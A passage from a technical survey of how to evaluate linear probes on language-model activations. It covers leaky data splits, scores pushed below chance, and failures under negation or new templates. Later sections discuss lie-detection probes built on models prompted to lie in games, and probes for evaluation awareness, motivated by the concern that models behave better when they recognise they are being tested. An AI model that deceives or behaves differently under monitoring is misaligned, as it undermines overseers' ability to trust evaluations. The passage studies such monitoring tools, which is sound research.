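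Cao and colleagues report no random split, so their results don't show how much shared words would have raised the scores. The results do support the low result for BERT, and Cao and colleagues used thousands of lemmas, while Ravichander and colleagues used nine broader terms. Some information about relations carries over to new words, but a simple probe recovers little of it.

### Holding out countries and centuries

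In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. On the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world (an R² of 0.91), 86% for places in the United States and 36% for places in New York City.

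They pointed out that a probe could get a high score without the model having anything like a map. Suppose the model has one feature per country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe can then calculate

latitude = sum over all countries of (country feature × average latitude of that country)

Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in. A probe could still learn where each country is from its training labels, and put every place at the centre of its country. Holding out single cities can't reveal that the geography came from the labels, because the country's other cities are still in the training set.

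So Gurnee and Tegmark held out one whole country at a time, and likewise one state, borough, century, decade or year. They measured proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted position is closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average errors were:

| Block | Error with the rest of the block in training | Error with the whole block held out |
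|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (entertainment) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed far below the error from guessing. For scale, a probe that could tell only which third of the world's places a name belonged to, and guessed within that third, would score about 0.167. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to other places, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, a probe could use a feature for West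 Africa to place Ghana near Nigeria without training on any place in Ghana.

Probe performance on dates hardly dropped when whole centuries and decades were held out, but this was also an easier test. Most held-out periods lie between two others in the training data, so the probe only has to interpolate.

When the probes had to locate a type of place missing from their training data, such as natural landmarks, the error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. When they had to date a missing type of entertainment work, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, more than when a whole decade was missing. The probe still put the works in roughly the right order, so the problem seems to have been mainly a shift in the predicted dates.

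Names can also help predict locations. Garg predicted the same coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences, and got an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York. The probes on the largest model did much better for the world and the United States. For New York, the probes' R² of 0.36 was within the margin of error of the spelling score, which is consistent with the near-chance result for held-out boroughs. The original split had already kept all locations in the same New York complex on the same side of the split, but different complexes still shared borough names and numbers. For entertainment, where the split held out whole creators, spelling reached only 0.16.

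Splitting data into contiguous blocks also matters for long sequences, as it did for the brain recordings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models that read the output of a random process with hidden states track the probability of each hidden state. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the probe's median R² was 0.986 when positions were split at random and 0.970 when it trained on one unbroken stretch and was tested on the next. The drop was much larger for one slowly changing process, where the R² for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

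### People and questions in hallucination probes

A hallucination probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. If the model has learned little about a person, most of its answers about that person will be wrong, so the probe can predict errors by recognizing the person.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of holding out people on ScientistQA, which has several questions about each person. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on the activations of a Llama model, using questions for which the model appeared to know the relevant facts. AUROC was 0.90 when questions were split at random. When people were held out, it was 0.77 in their table and 0.73 in their text. The grouped test also used five folds, while the random one used single held-out sets. But a second detector, which removes keywords from the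 question and measures how the model's preference between answers changes, lost only about one point when people were held out. This suggests that the held-out people were not much harder in general, and that the activation probe had relied on recognizing people. Tong and colleagues list similar gaps for Mistral and Qwen models but also write that they did not complete the comparison for them, so the Llama figures are more reliable.

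Researchers can also hold out whole questions, as Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) did in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They generated ten answers to each question. If a random quarter of such answers goes into the test set, about 94% of questions have answers in both the training and test sets. Sharma and colleagues found that this overlap can inflate detection scores, and that the released code of an earlier detector, HARP, splits the data this way.

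Even then, a detector can score well by identifying hard questions. Their test set included questions that the model never answered correctly, and an ordinary AUROC compares answers to different questions. So they also calculated AUROC among answers to the same question, where a detector that gives all ten of a question's answers the same score gets 0.5. Like the mismatched pairs of Levy and colleagues, this test keeps one half of the pair fixed and changes the other, so a detector can't score well from the question alone.

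## Can a leaky split make a score too low?

Related rows on both sides of a split usually raise a probe's score, but they can also lower it to well below chance. The direction depends on whether related rows tend to have the same label. A model gets most questions about an obscure person wrong, so a hallucination probe scores higher on those questions if its training data included others about the same person. Truth datasets, however, often contain equally many true and false statements about each entity, so that its name doesn't reveal the label. If a random split puts more of an entity's true statements in the training set, more of its false ones are left for the test set, and a probe that has learned to associate that entity with true statements will tend to misclassify them.

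### Remembering the wrong majority

Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts two of them in the test set. A probe that can't detect truth from the activations, but can detect whether a statement is about India, gives every statement about India the label that was most common among the India statements in the training set.

| Test statements | Probability | Left in training | Accuracy on the test statements |
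|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 | 3 true, 5 false | 0% |
| Both false | 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 | 5 true, 3 false | 0% |
| One of each | 5/9 | 4 true, 4 false | 50% |

In the last case neither label has a majority, so the probe assigns the same label to both statements and gets one right. Its expected accuracy across all cases is 5/9 × 1/2 = 5/18, or about 28%. If an entity has only one true and one false statement, and the split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe was trained only on the wrong label for that entity and scores 0%.

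The 1,200 rows about cities, Spanish words and companies fall between these cases. Each subject has two true and two false rows, so two of the other three rows about a test row's subject have the opposite label. With 20% of rows in the test set, a probe that predicted the majority label among each subject's training rows would score about 16%.

The cause is that the labels have a fixed total. Write true as +1 and false as −1, so that N balanced labels add up to 0. Their sum never varies, so its variance is 0. That variance is also N, from the labels themselves, plus N(N − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two labels drawn without replacement. It follows that

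N + N(N − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(N − 1).

The correlation is −1 for a pair, −1/9 for ten statements and about −0.0007 for 1,500. With a fifth of the rows in the test set, the majority rule would score about 42% on an entity with 100 statements and about 48% on one with 1,500. Small balanced groups therefore lower the score most. In Yuval and Rosset's formula, the covariance between predictions and outcomes in cross-validation is negative in this case, so cross-validation overstates the error on new entities.

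A leak lowers accuracy less when the probe can read the property easily, because the probe then relies less on memorizing entities. But a drop from 75% to 65% would be hard to notice, since people only question scores below 50% and 65% looks like an ordinary result.

### The "India" explanation

One such score came up in the comments on Marks's (2024) blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* Marks tested whether linear probes can read the exclusive or (XOR) of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. He used 1,500 city statements from *The Geometry of Truth* and their 1,500 negations, training on 80% of each set. As a control, he shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned but still lets a probe recognize words. Some accuracies on the shuffled network were well under 50%.

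A reader objected that a probe that finds only noise should learn to predict the more common label and score at least 50%. Marks suggested that the probe for truth had learned correlations that the split created by chance. If most of the training statements that mention India are true, the probe learns to call such statements true. Mentioning India has no correlation with truth in the full dataset, so the correlation must be reversed in the test set. The reader's argument assumed that the training and test sets were independent, but Marks concluded that they were not, and added that people split small datasets this way all the time.

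The explanation fits the data well. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its label but leaves the city and country unchanged, so each city and each country occurs in exactly as many true statements as false ones. The probe could also have memorized its training rows, because there were only 2,400 of them and each activation has 5,120 numbers.

The reader proposed drawing both sets from the full data with replacement, for example 500 training and 100 test rows from each set of 1,500. The test labels then no longer depend on which rows went into training, and a probe that memorizes only entities scores 50% on average. But at those sizes, about 28% of test rows would also be in the training set, and this ordinary leakage would help a probe that memorizes whole statements.

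Marks instead ran the probes on 10,000 new inputs, each made of random model-generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The accuracies far below 50% disappeared. The new dataset had more training rows than the probe had weights, which limits memorization, but it also had no cities with two true and two false statements each. Marks treated the result as a check that a larger dataset solves the problem. However, adding more cities with four statements each would only limit memorization, because a split would still leave each city unbalanced.

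### Pairs with opposite labels

Matched pairs are common in probing datasets because the two versions differ in little except the property of interest, but they are the worst case for a random split. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, encountered this problem with NQ-Swap, a set of questions with accompanying passages. Each example has an ordinary version and one in which the dataset's builders replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type, so the passage contradicts what a model is likely to remember. Yen trained linear probes on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart.

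When Yen split the rows at random, many test rows had a near-copy in training with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. When both versions of an example stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy was 56%. If a random split puts a fifth of the rows in the test set, about 80% of the test rows have their partner in training. A probe that always copied the partner's label, and guessed when there was no partner, would score about 10%. The layer 8 probe scored higher than that on the random split, but below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

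Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer. How much the leak lowers accuracy depends on how easily a probe can recognize the passage compared with the conflict, which varies by layer. Early layers, where words are easiest to identify, may look worse than they are. The leaky split may have done little harm to Yen's own choice of layer. Layer 20, chosen under that split, had an accuracy of 0.88 when pairs were kept together, about the best of any layer.

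Layer 20 was still a poor choice for Yen's purpose. Yen wanted to detect when the model, asked to break a biography into separate claims, replaced an altered year with the one it remembered. In a controlled comparison of claims with the remembered year and claims with the altered one, the NQ-Swap probe had an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, even though its accuracy on NQ-Swap was lower at layer 28 (0.82). Fixing the split corrected the NQ-Swap score, but that score did not predict how well the probe would transfer to the biography claims.

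A count of separated pairs isn't enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low, because the direction of the error depends on the labels. *PRISM* (2026), which tests claims that models fake good behaviour under monitoring, audits a published probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being tested. The released code split the real and hypothetical versions of each prompt independently, and 676 of 1,370 test examples had their partner in training. *PRISM* expects this to inflate a probe's score. It would if partners usually had the same label, but partners with opposite labels would lower the score. The overlap made little difference to a simple classifier that used only the words. It scored 96.5% on the original split and 96.0% after the auditors kept partners together and removed duplicates.

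### Balance in the whole dataset

This can happen even when no entity recurs, because the whole dataset also has a fixed number of positive rows. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied cross-validation with one test row per fold. In a dataset of N rows, the share of positives in the training set is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out row is positive than when it is negative. Many classifiers predict close to that share when the features are uninformative, so held-out positives get slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. Even this tiny difference can greatly lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. On random features with random labels, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers were much less affected, at 0.48.

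Larger test folds weaken the effect. Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor that ignores the data and outputs minus the average training label. Its AUROC was perfect with one row left out and 0.55 with 100 of the 250 to 300 rows left out. Giving every fold exactly the same share of positives removes the problem. Where that isn't possible, they drop one random training row whose label is the opposite of the test row's. This raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 public datasets. AUROC can also be calculated within each fold and then averaged, since all the test rows in a fold share the same training set. This is impossible with one test row per fold.

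Researchers can also create such a constraint themselves. Some subtract each class's average activation before cross-validation, to remove a difference they don't want the probe to use. If they compute the averages over all rows, the activations in each class then sum to zero. If t of a class's n rows are in the test set and average m, the n − t training rows must average −t·m/(n − t), which points in the opposite direction. *PRISM* derives the resulting AUROC for a probe that assigns each row to the nearest class average. With 100 rows per class, five folds and activations that vary equally in 50 directions, the formula gives about 0.08 for data with no signal. In practice, scores can be too high or too low. On the study's data, a small neural network scored 0.63 and 0.78 where 0.5 was expected, because it could use differences other than the averages. Computing the averages from the training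 rows alone avoids the problem.

Holding out whole groups doesn't always help either. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging with four scanning runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. Suppose the signal depends only on order, and is 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. If a run in which A came first is held out, A has the values 10, 20 and 20 in the other three runs, and B has 20, 10 and 10. A classifier learns that high values mean A and gets both test trials wrong. Both test trials are wrong whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%, even though no run is ever in both the training and test sets.

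The design is balanced across runs but not within them, so leaving out one run leaves the rest unbalanced. Leaving out two runs with opposite orders keeps the rest balanced and gives a score of 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run also gives 50% on average, but any single experiment would score 0%, 75% or 100%.

In the city data, grouping by city is enough if each city comes with both its affirmed and negated statements. Every country paired with a city then occurs once in a true statement about that city and once in a false one, so holding out whole cities keeps each country balanced in both the training and test sets. With affirmed statements alone, statements that name India are true for Indian cities and false for others, so holding out some Indian cities leaves too many false statements about India in the training set.

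### Telling the artefact from a reversal

A probe can also score below chance for a reason unrelated to the split. It may have learned a real feature whose relation to the label flips in the test data. Marks and Tegmark found a likely case in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction from false to true statements reverses when the statements are negated. They suggest that these layers represent something like how closely a city and a country are associated, which correlates with truth in "is in" statements and with falsehood in "is not in" statements.

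Memorization can also push a probe's score below 50%. If a probe trains on "The city of Lyon is in France" and the test set has "The city of Lyon is not in France", having memorized "Lyon, France: true" gives the wrong answer, just as the association feature does. To check for this, a researcher can train the probe on affirmed statements about some cities and test it on negated statements about others. If the low score came only from memorized cities, it should rise to about 50%, or higher if the probe can also detect truth. If the probe learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation, the score stays below 50% however many new cities are tested. Reversing the probe's answers should then give a score above 50% on negated statements about another set of new cities.

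Görgen and colleagues propose a check that needs no activations. The researcher keeps the labels, split and classifier but replaces the data with a variable from the experimental design, such as trial order. In their example, the classifier then scores 0%, which identifies the cause. For a probe, the natural replacement is a code for each row's city, country or pair. These codes contain no information about truth in a balanced dataset, so a score well below 50% means the split caused it. A score near 50% rules out only the codes the researcher tried.

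Neither check covers every low score. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) describes data on which a trained classifier reliably does worse than guessing on unseen rows. The smallest example is XOR with one row for each of the four combinations of two features, where a classifier trained on any three rows always gets the fourth wrong. No regrouping can fix this, because the classifier needs all four rows to learn the rule.

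When a probe moves to a new task, chance alignment is a more likely explanation for a low score. Yen's NQ-Swap probes, trained on a split that kept pairs together, had AUROCs of 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11 for detecting replaced years. But random directions in the activations also gave scores far from 0.5. At layer 28, for instance, 95% of them scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the controlled comparison. The probes' scores at layers 8 and 11 were within the range for random directions too, so they are not evidence that the probe had found a feature that reverses on the new task.

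## What changes when the wording or format is new?

A split that holds out cities or people can leave the sentences around them unchanged. If the training data contain only sentences like "The city of Lyon is in France", a probe can learn a feature that goes with truth in that template and not in others. Negation is the clearest case. If a probe detects only whether the city belongs to the country, much as Marks and Tegmark suspected for early layers, it gives these labels:

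| Statement | Does the city match the country? | Correct label | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Lyon is in France. | Yes | True | True |
| The city of Lyon is in Japan. | No | False | False |
| The city of Lyon is not in France. | Yes | False | True |
| The city of Lyon is not in Japan. | No | True | False |

The probe is right on every affirmed statement and wrong on every negated one. Testing it on new cities won't reveal these errors if all the test statements are affirmed.

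### Early failures on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe from an earlier study, a small neural network, on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained it on statements about several topics, nearly all of them affirmative, and tested it on a topic they had left out. Accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts and 72–77% on companies, depending on the layer. When they negated the test statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 37–41% on facts and 43–56% on companies.

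A probe that had learned only a matching feature would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would misclassify the negation of each statement it had classified correctly. The actual scores were between 18% and 50%, so the probes had probably learned a mixture of features. Memorized facts can't explain the low scores, because the training data contained no statements from the tested topic.

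Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the affirmed topics, including facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had found something that correlates with truth in the training data, not a representation of truth. The second test is harder to interpret than the first because the training data now included the affirmed version of each negated fact, with the opposite label, so any memorization would have lowered the score.

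### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains these failures with two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements whether they are affirmed or negated. The other also separates them, but it reverses when statements are negated, as the matching feature does.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. A simplified version of their account is

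h = c + t·g + t·p·m + everything else

where h is the activation, c is a constant, g is the general truth direction and m is the direction that depends on polarity. The product t·p is +1 when the city and country match and −1 when they don't. Ignoring the other terms, a probe with weights w gives the score

t × (w·g + w·m) on affirmed statements and t × (w·g − w·m) on negated ones.

Training on affirmed statements favors a probe with a large sum w·g + w·m, regardless of which term contributes more. If w·m is larger, the scores on negated statements have the wrong sign.

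A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmed statements has w = 2(g + m). If g and m are at right angles, its score on negated statements is 2t × (|g|² − |m|²), so false statements score higher than true ones whenever m is longer than g. For example, if g has length 1 and m has length 2, true and false statements score +10 and −10 when affirmed, but −6 and +6 when negated. Training on both affirmed and negated statements prevents this reversal, because the probe then has to rely on g.

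*Truth is Universal* reports that the two directions appear in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and that a classifier based on them distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

### The result depends on the layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer instead of choosing one. They trained linear probes on affirmed city statements and tested them on negated ones. Most of their reported results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

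From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmed statements were nearly perfect on affirmed statements outside their training data. On negated statements, however, their AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement. A researcher who looked only at scores on affirmed statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 6.

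Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. In the middle layers, the general direction's share became the larger one and the polarity-dependent direction's share shrank. The simple formula predicts this order, with a reversal while m is longer than g and then a recovery. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

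Poulis and colleagues also tested other ways of asking about the same cities. A probe trained on single statements at layer 25 transferred well to negations and to two statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Training on lists of two cities, a more similar template, didn't help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The longer lists require counting, so these tests change both the template and the difficulty of the task. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the statements also get longer as the tasks get harder.

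In another test, the researchers kept the statement the same but put a question before it ("Is the following correct?") and the word "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the weights of probes trained on these prompts were almost at right angles to those of the old probes. Two probes can point in quite different directions and still classify each other's data, so the angle alone doesn't show a complete failure to generalize. When the researchers applied the old probes to the new prompts, scores for single affirmed or negated statements dropped sharply only at certain layers, while the counting tasks showed a large gap throughout. Probes trained with differently worded questions had similar weights, so asking for a judgement at all seems to matter more than how the question is phrased.

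### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the model matters more than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of 6 |
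|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find it when the representation is consistent. The trend across models supports this, though 0.5 is a low threshold. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model, chosen by how well it separated true from false statements. For the 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the choice of layer rather than the model as a whole.

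Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that negation barely changed the AUROC of activation probes, and they attributed the failures in earlier work to the trained probe, not the model's representation. This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues' results, but Haller's team trained new probes on the negated statements, while Bao's team reused probes trained on affirmed ones.

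The formula above shows how both results can hold. Among negated statements alone, truth lies along g − m. A new probe can learn that direction, and will do well as long as g − m isn't too short. A high score shows that the activations separate true negated statements from false ones, but not that the same direction works for affirmed statements, which is what Bao and colleagues tested.

The two kinds of test can be combined. Write A(old, new) for the AUROC of a probe trained on the old wording and tested on the new, and so on. The drop from a change in wording then has two parts:

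A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(old, old) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(old, new)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the property is to read in the new wording, even for a probe trained on that wording. The second measures how much is lost because the old probe doesn't fit the new wording. For negated statements in early layers, nearly all of the loss is in the second bracket.

### Typos, word order and translation

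Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. They then trained and tested probes on each altered version, using ten models and four datasets. They measured how unusual an altered statement was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

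Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text more unusual. Translation lowered it more than the change in perplexity would suggest. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so it wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

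These results mean that the probe isn't always the cause of a low score on new wording. But the models' knowledge is probably less fragile than the results suggest. Up to five random character changes in a short statement can easily alter the name that determines whether it is true, and a human reader would also struggle with some of the altered statements. Haller and colleagues also used the layer that worked best on the original statements for the altered ones, although another layer might have worked better for unusual text.

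Larger models did not always do better. The largest Llama models did best in Bao and colleagues' negation test, but under Haller and colleagues' alterations, Llama 3.1 70B declined fastest on simple statements and a much smaller Gemma model hardly declined. Good performance with one change of wording is therefore weak evidence of how well a model or probe will perform with another.

### A lie earlier in the conversation

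Probes for truth usually read the activation at the last token. That token comes immediately after the claim in a single statement, but in a conversation several sentences may separate the claim from the last token.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested how probes handle a change of format in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three kinds of short conversation, in which an assistant gives the true or false information at the end. In longer versions, unrelated small talk followed. For each test they also held out a topic, so the test data combined a new format with new subject matter. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each, one from Meta and one from Mistral.

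Linear probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations but poorly to the longer ones, and training on short conversations instead didn't fix this. The poor transfer to longer conversations weakens the short-conversation result as evidence of a general lie detector, because the short conversations changed the format but kept the false claim at the end.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation, in both training and test data, with a fixed phrase, an instruction to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer, though it slightly reduced transfer between some of the short formats. A control phrase, an instruction to count letters, helped less but was still better than no phrase. So part of the improvement came from giving every conversation the same ending, and part from asking about truth.

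Real use would be harder than this test. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each topic and format before scoring, including in the test data. This removes shifts that affect all statements in a format equally, but a monitor applied to a single new conversation has no such average to subtract.

### New topics in the same template

A probe that has learned only the template can still score well on held-out topics. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The dataset had 12 facts each from geography, science and history. For every fact, Nyoma collected the activation when the model answered honestly and when it lied. Probes trained on one domain had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

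But the lies all came from prompts that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the game would also score 1.000 on every domain, because the game is the same in geography, science and history. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned this surface difference.

*Rift* also reports an experiment that changed the template between training and testing. Nyoma trained probes on lies from either the fiction game or a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and tested them on lies from the other game. To compare models of different sizes, Nyoma replaced each activation with a list of its similarities to the activations from 48 neutral prompts. Mean AUROC was 0.873 when the probe was trained and tested on models from the same family and 0.821 across families.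 A probe that had learned only the wording of one game should have scored about 0.5, so some of what the probes learned applied to both games.

Both games instruct the model to say something false, so the probe may have transferred between them by detecting that instruction rather than deception. It may also have detected prompt length, since lie prompts were longer than honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the model families, Qwen and SmolLM2, stayed at 0.87–0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that the padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of the padding. The test also covered only the fiction game, not transfer between games.

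A cleaner comparison would put honest answers into the same games. Nyoma did this in another part of the study, but measured how complex the activations were instead of training a probe. The control was a cooperative version of the bluffing game, in which the model had to help a teammate.

### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used. If models behave better when they recognize a test, safety evaluations become less reliable, so researchers have tried to detect this recognition with probes. They usually take evaluation prompts from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and deployment prompts from ordinary chats. Benchmarks often use multiple choice, which is rare in chats.

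Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two factors with four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary chat requests, chat requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova trained one set of probes on the first two groups only, and another on all four. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes labelled these shares of each group as evaluation:

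| Prompts | Correct label | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The labels from the probe trained on two groups depended almost entirely on format, and the results were similar at the other layers. Length wasn't the cause, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chat requests. When rewriting made the chat requests sound academic but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language wasn't the cause either.

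The evidence is much weaker for Devbunova's interpretation of the last column, that the probe learned the underlying context once format no longer predicted the label. The test prompts were a random 20% of the same four groups, so the probe only needed to recognize each group. If the groups are easy to recognize, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of them, even a meaningless one that puts benchmark questions and chat requests in one class and the remaining two groups in the other.

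The text also contained clues to the group besides context. A single model wrote all the rewritten requests, and its style may be recognizable. The dialogue openings are a questionable example of evaluation, since the first line of a conversation need not look like a test. Devbunova calls them an approximation.

Tests on prompts from new sources support this doubt. Devbunova gave the probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. Both probes labelled all 920 as deployment. A probe that detects evaluation context in general should have labelled at least some of them as evaluation, unless the model represents them as real requests.

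### Removing format from the activations

Researchers can also try to subtract the effect of format from the activations instead of changing the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* for probes that seemed to detect what kind of reasoning a model was using. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), ARC-Challenge (induction) and αNLI (abduction, or choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation.

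Every question's label was the benchmark it came from, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject matter and number of answer options. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so the number of options was not the only clue.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained all of the original result.

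This drop would have occurred even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. A regression on the source subtracts each benchmark's average activation. Because each benchmark was also one of the three classes, this gave all three classes practically the same average, and a linear probe had almost nothing to distinguish them by. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length, but they left that test for later work.

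The data therefore can't show whether the model has separate representations for the three kinds of reasoning. The probe that identified the benchmark is enough to show that the 100% result isn't evidence that it does. Two further checks gave weak support for the same conclusion. One compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each kind, and the other altered the model's activations on at most 15 questions.

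### Three remedies compared

Holding out templates, matching them across classes and regressing format out solve different problems.

Holding out templates tests directly whether a probe works on new wording. It exposes shortcuts, such as the fiction game in *Rift*, and features that reverse, such as the match between a city and a country. The researcher needs several templates for each class, and they must differ in the relevant way. Replacing "is in" with "is located in" would not have revealed the problem with negation. The test does not improve the probe. A low score may also partly mean that the property is harder to read in the new wording, and training another probe on the new templates shows how much of the low score this explains.

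Matching means using every template equally often in each class, so that the template doesn't predict the label. It is the best protection against a probe that only detects a prompt format, but it doesn't protect against reversals. The 1,200 rows about cities, Spanish words and companies are perfectly matched, yet a probe trained on the three affirmed frames could still get every negated statement wrong. Adding negated statements to the training data solves this problem, but another new template may cause a different one.

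Regression is useful when the researcher can't collect better data, but its cost depends on how closely format and label are related. Suppose that the label y and the format f each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that their correlation is r. Along one direction, let the activation be

h = a·y + b·f + noise

where a is the real signal and b is the effect of format. A regression of h on f alone estimates the format effect as b + a·r, because it also credits format with the part of the signal that correlates with it. After subtraction, a × (y − r·f) plus noise remains. The variance of the signal has shrunk from a² to a² × (1 − r²).

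When format and label are uncorrelated (r = 0), regression removes the format effect and leaves the signal intact. It leaves 75% of the signal's variance at r = 0.5, 36% at r = 0.8, and none at r = 1, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data. A drop in accuracy after regression is therefore hard to interpret unless format and label were close to independent before regression. Regression removes only average differences between formats. In the negation example, true and false statements are equally common in both polarities, so subtracting each polarity's average would leave the reversal in place.

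The researcher can keep more of the signal by including both y and f in the regression and subtracting only the part due to f, as estimated on the training rows. This compares formats within each class, so it needs some rows of each class in each format. Devbunova's four groups provide these rows, at least roughly, but Sahoo and colleagues' three benchmarks don't, and no choice of regression can make up for the missing combinations. The method would need deductive, inductive and abductive questions written in the same format, which Sahoo and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks.

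## What changes when the topic is new?

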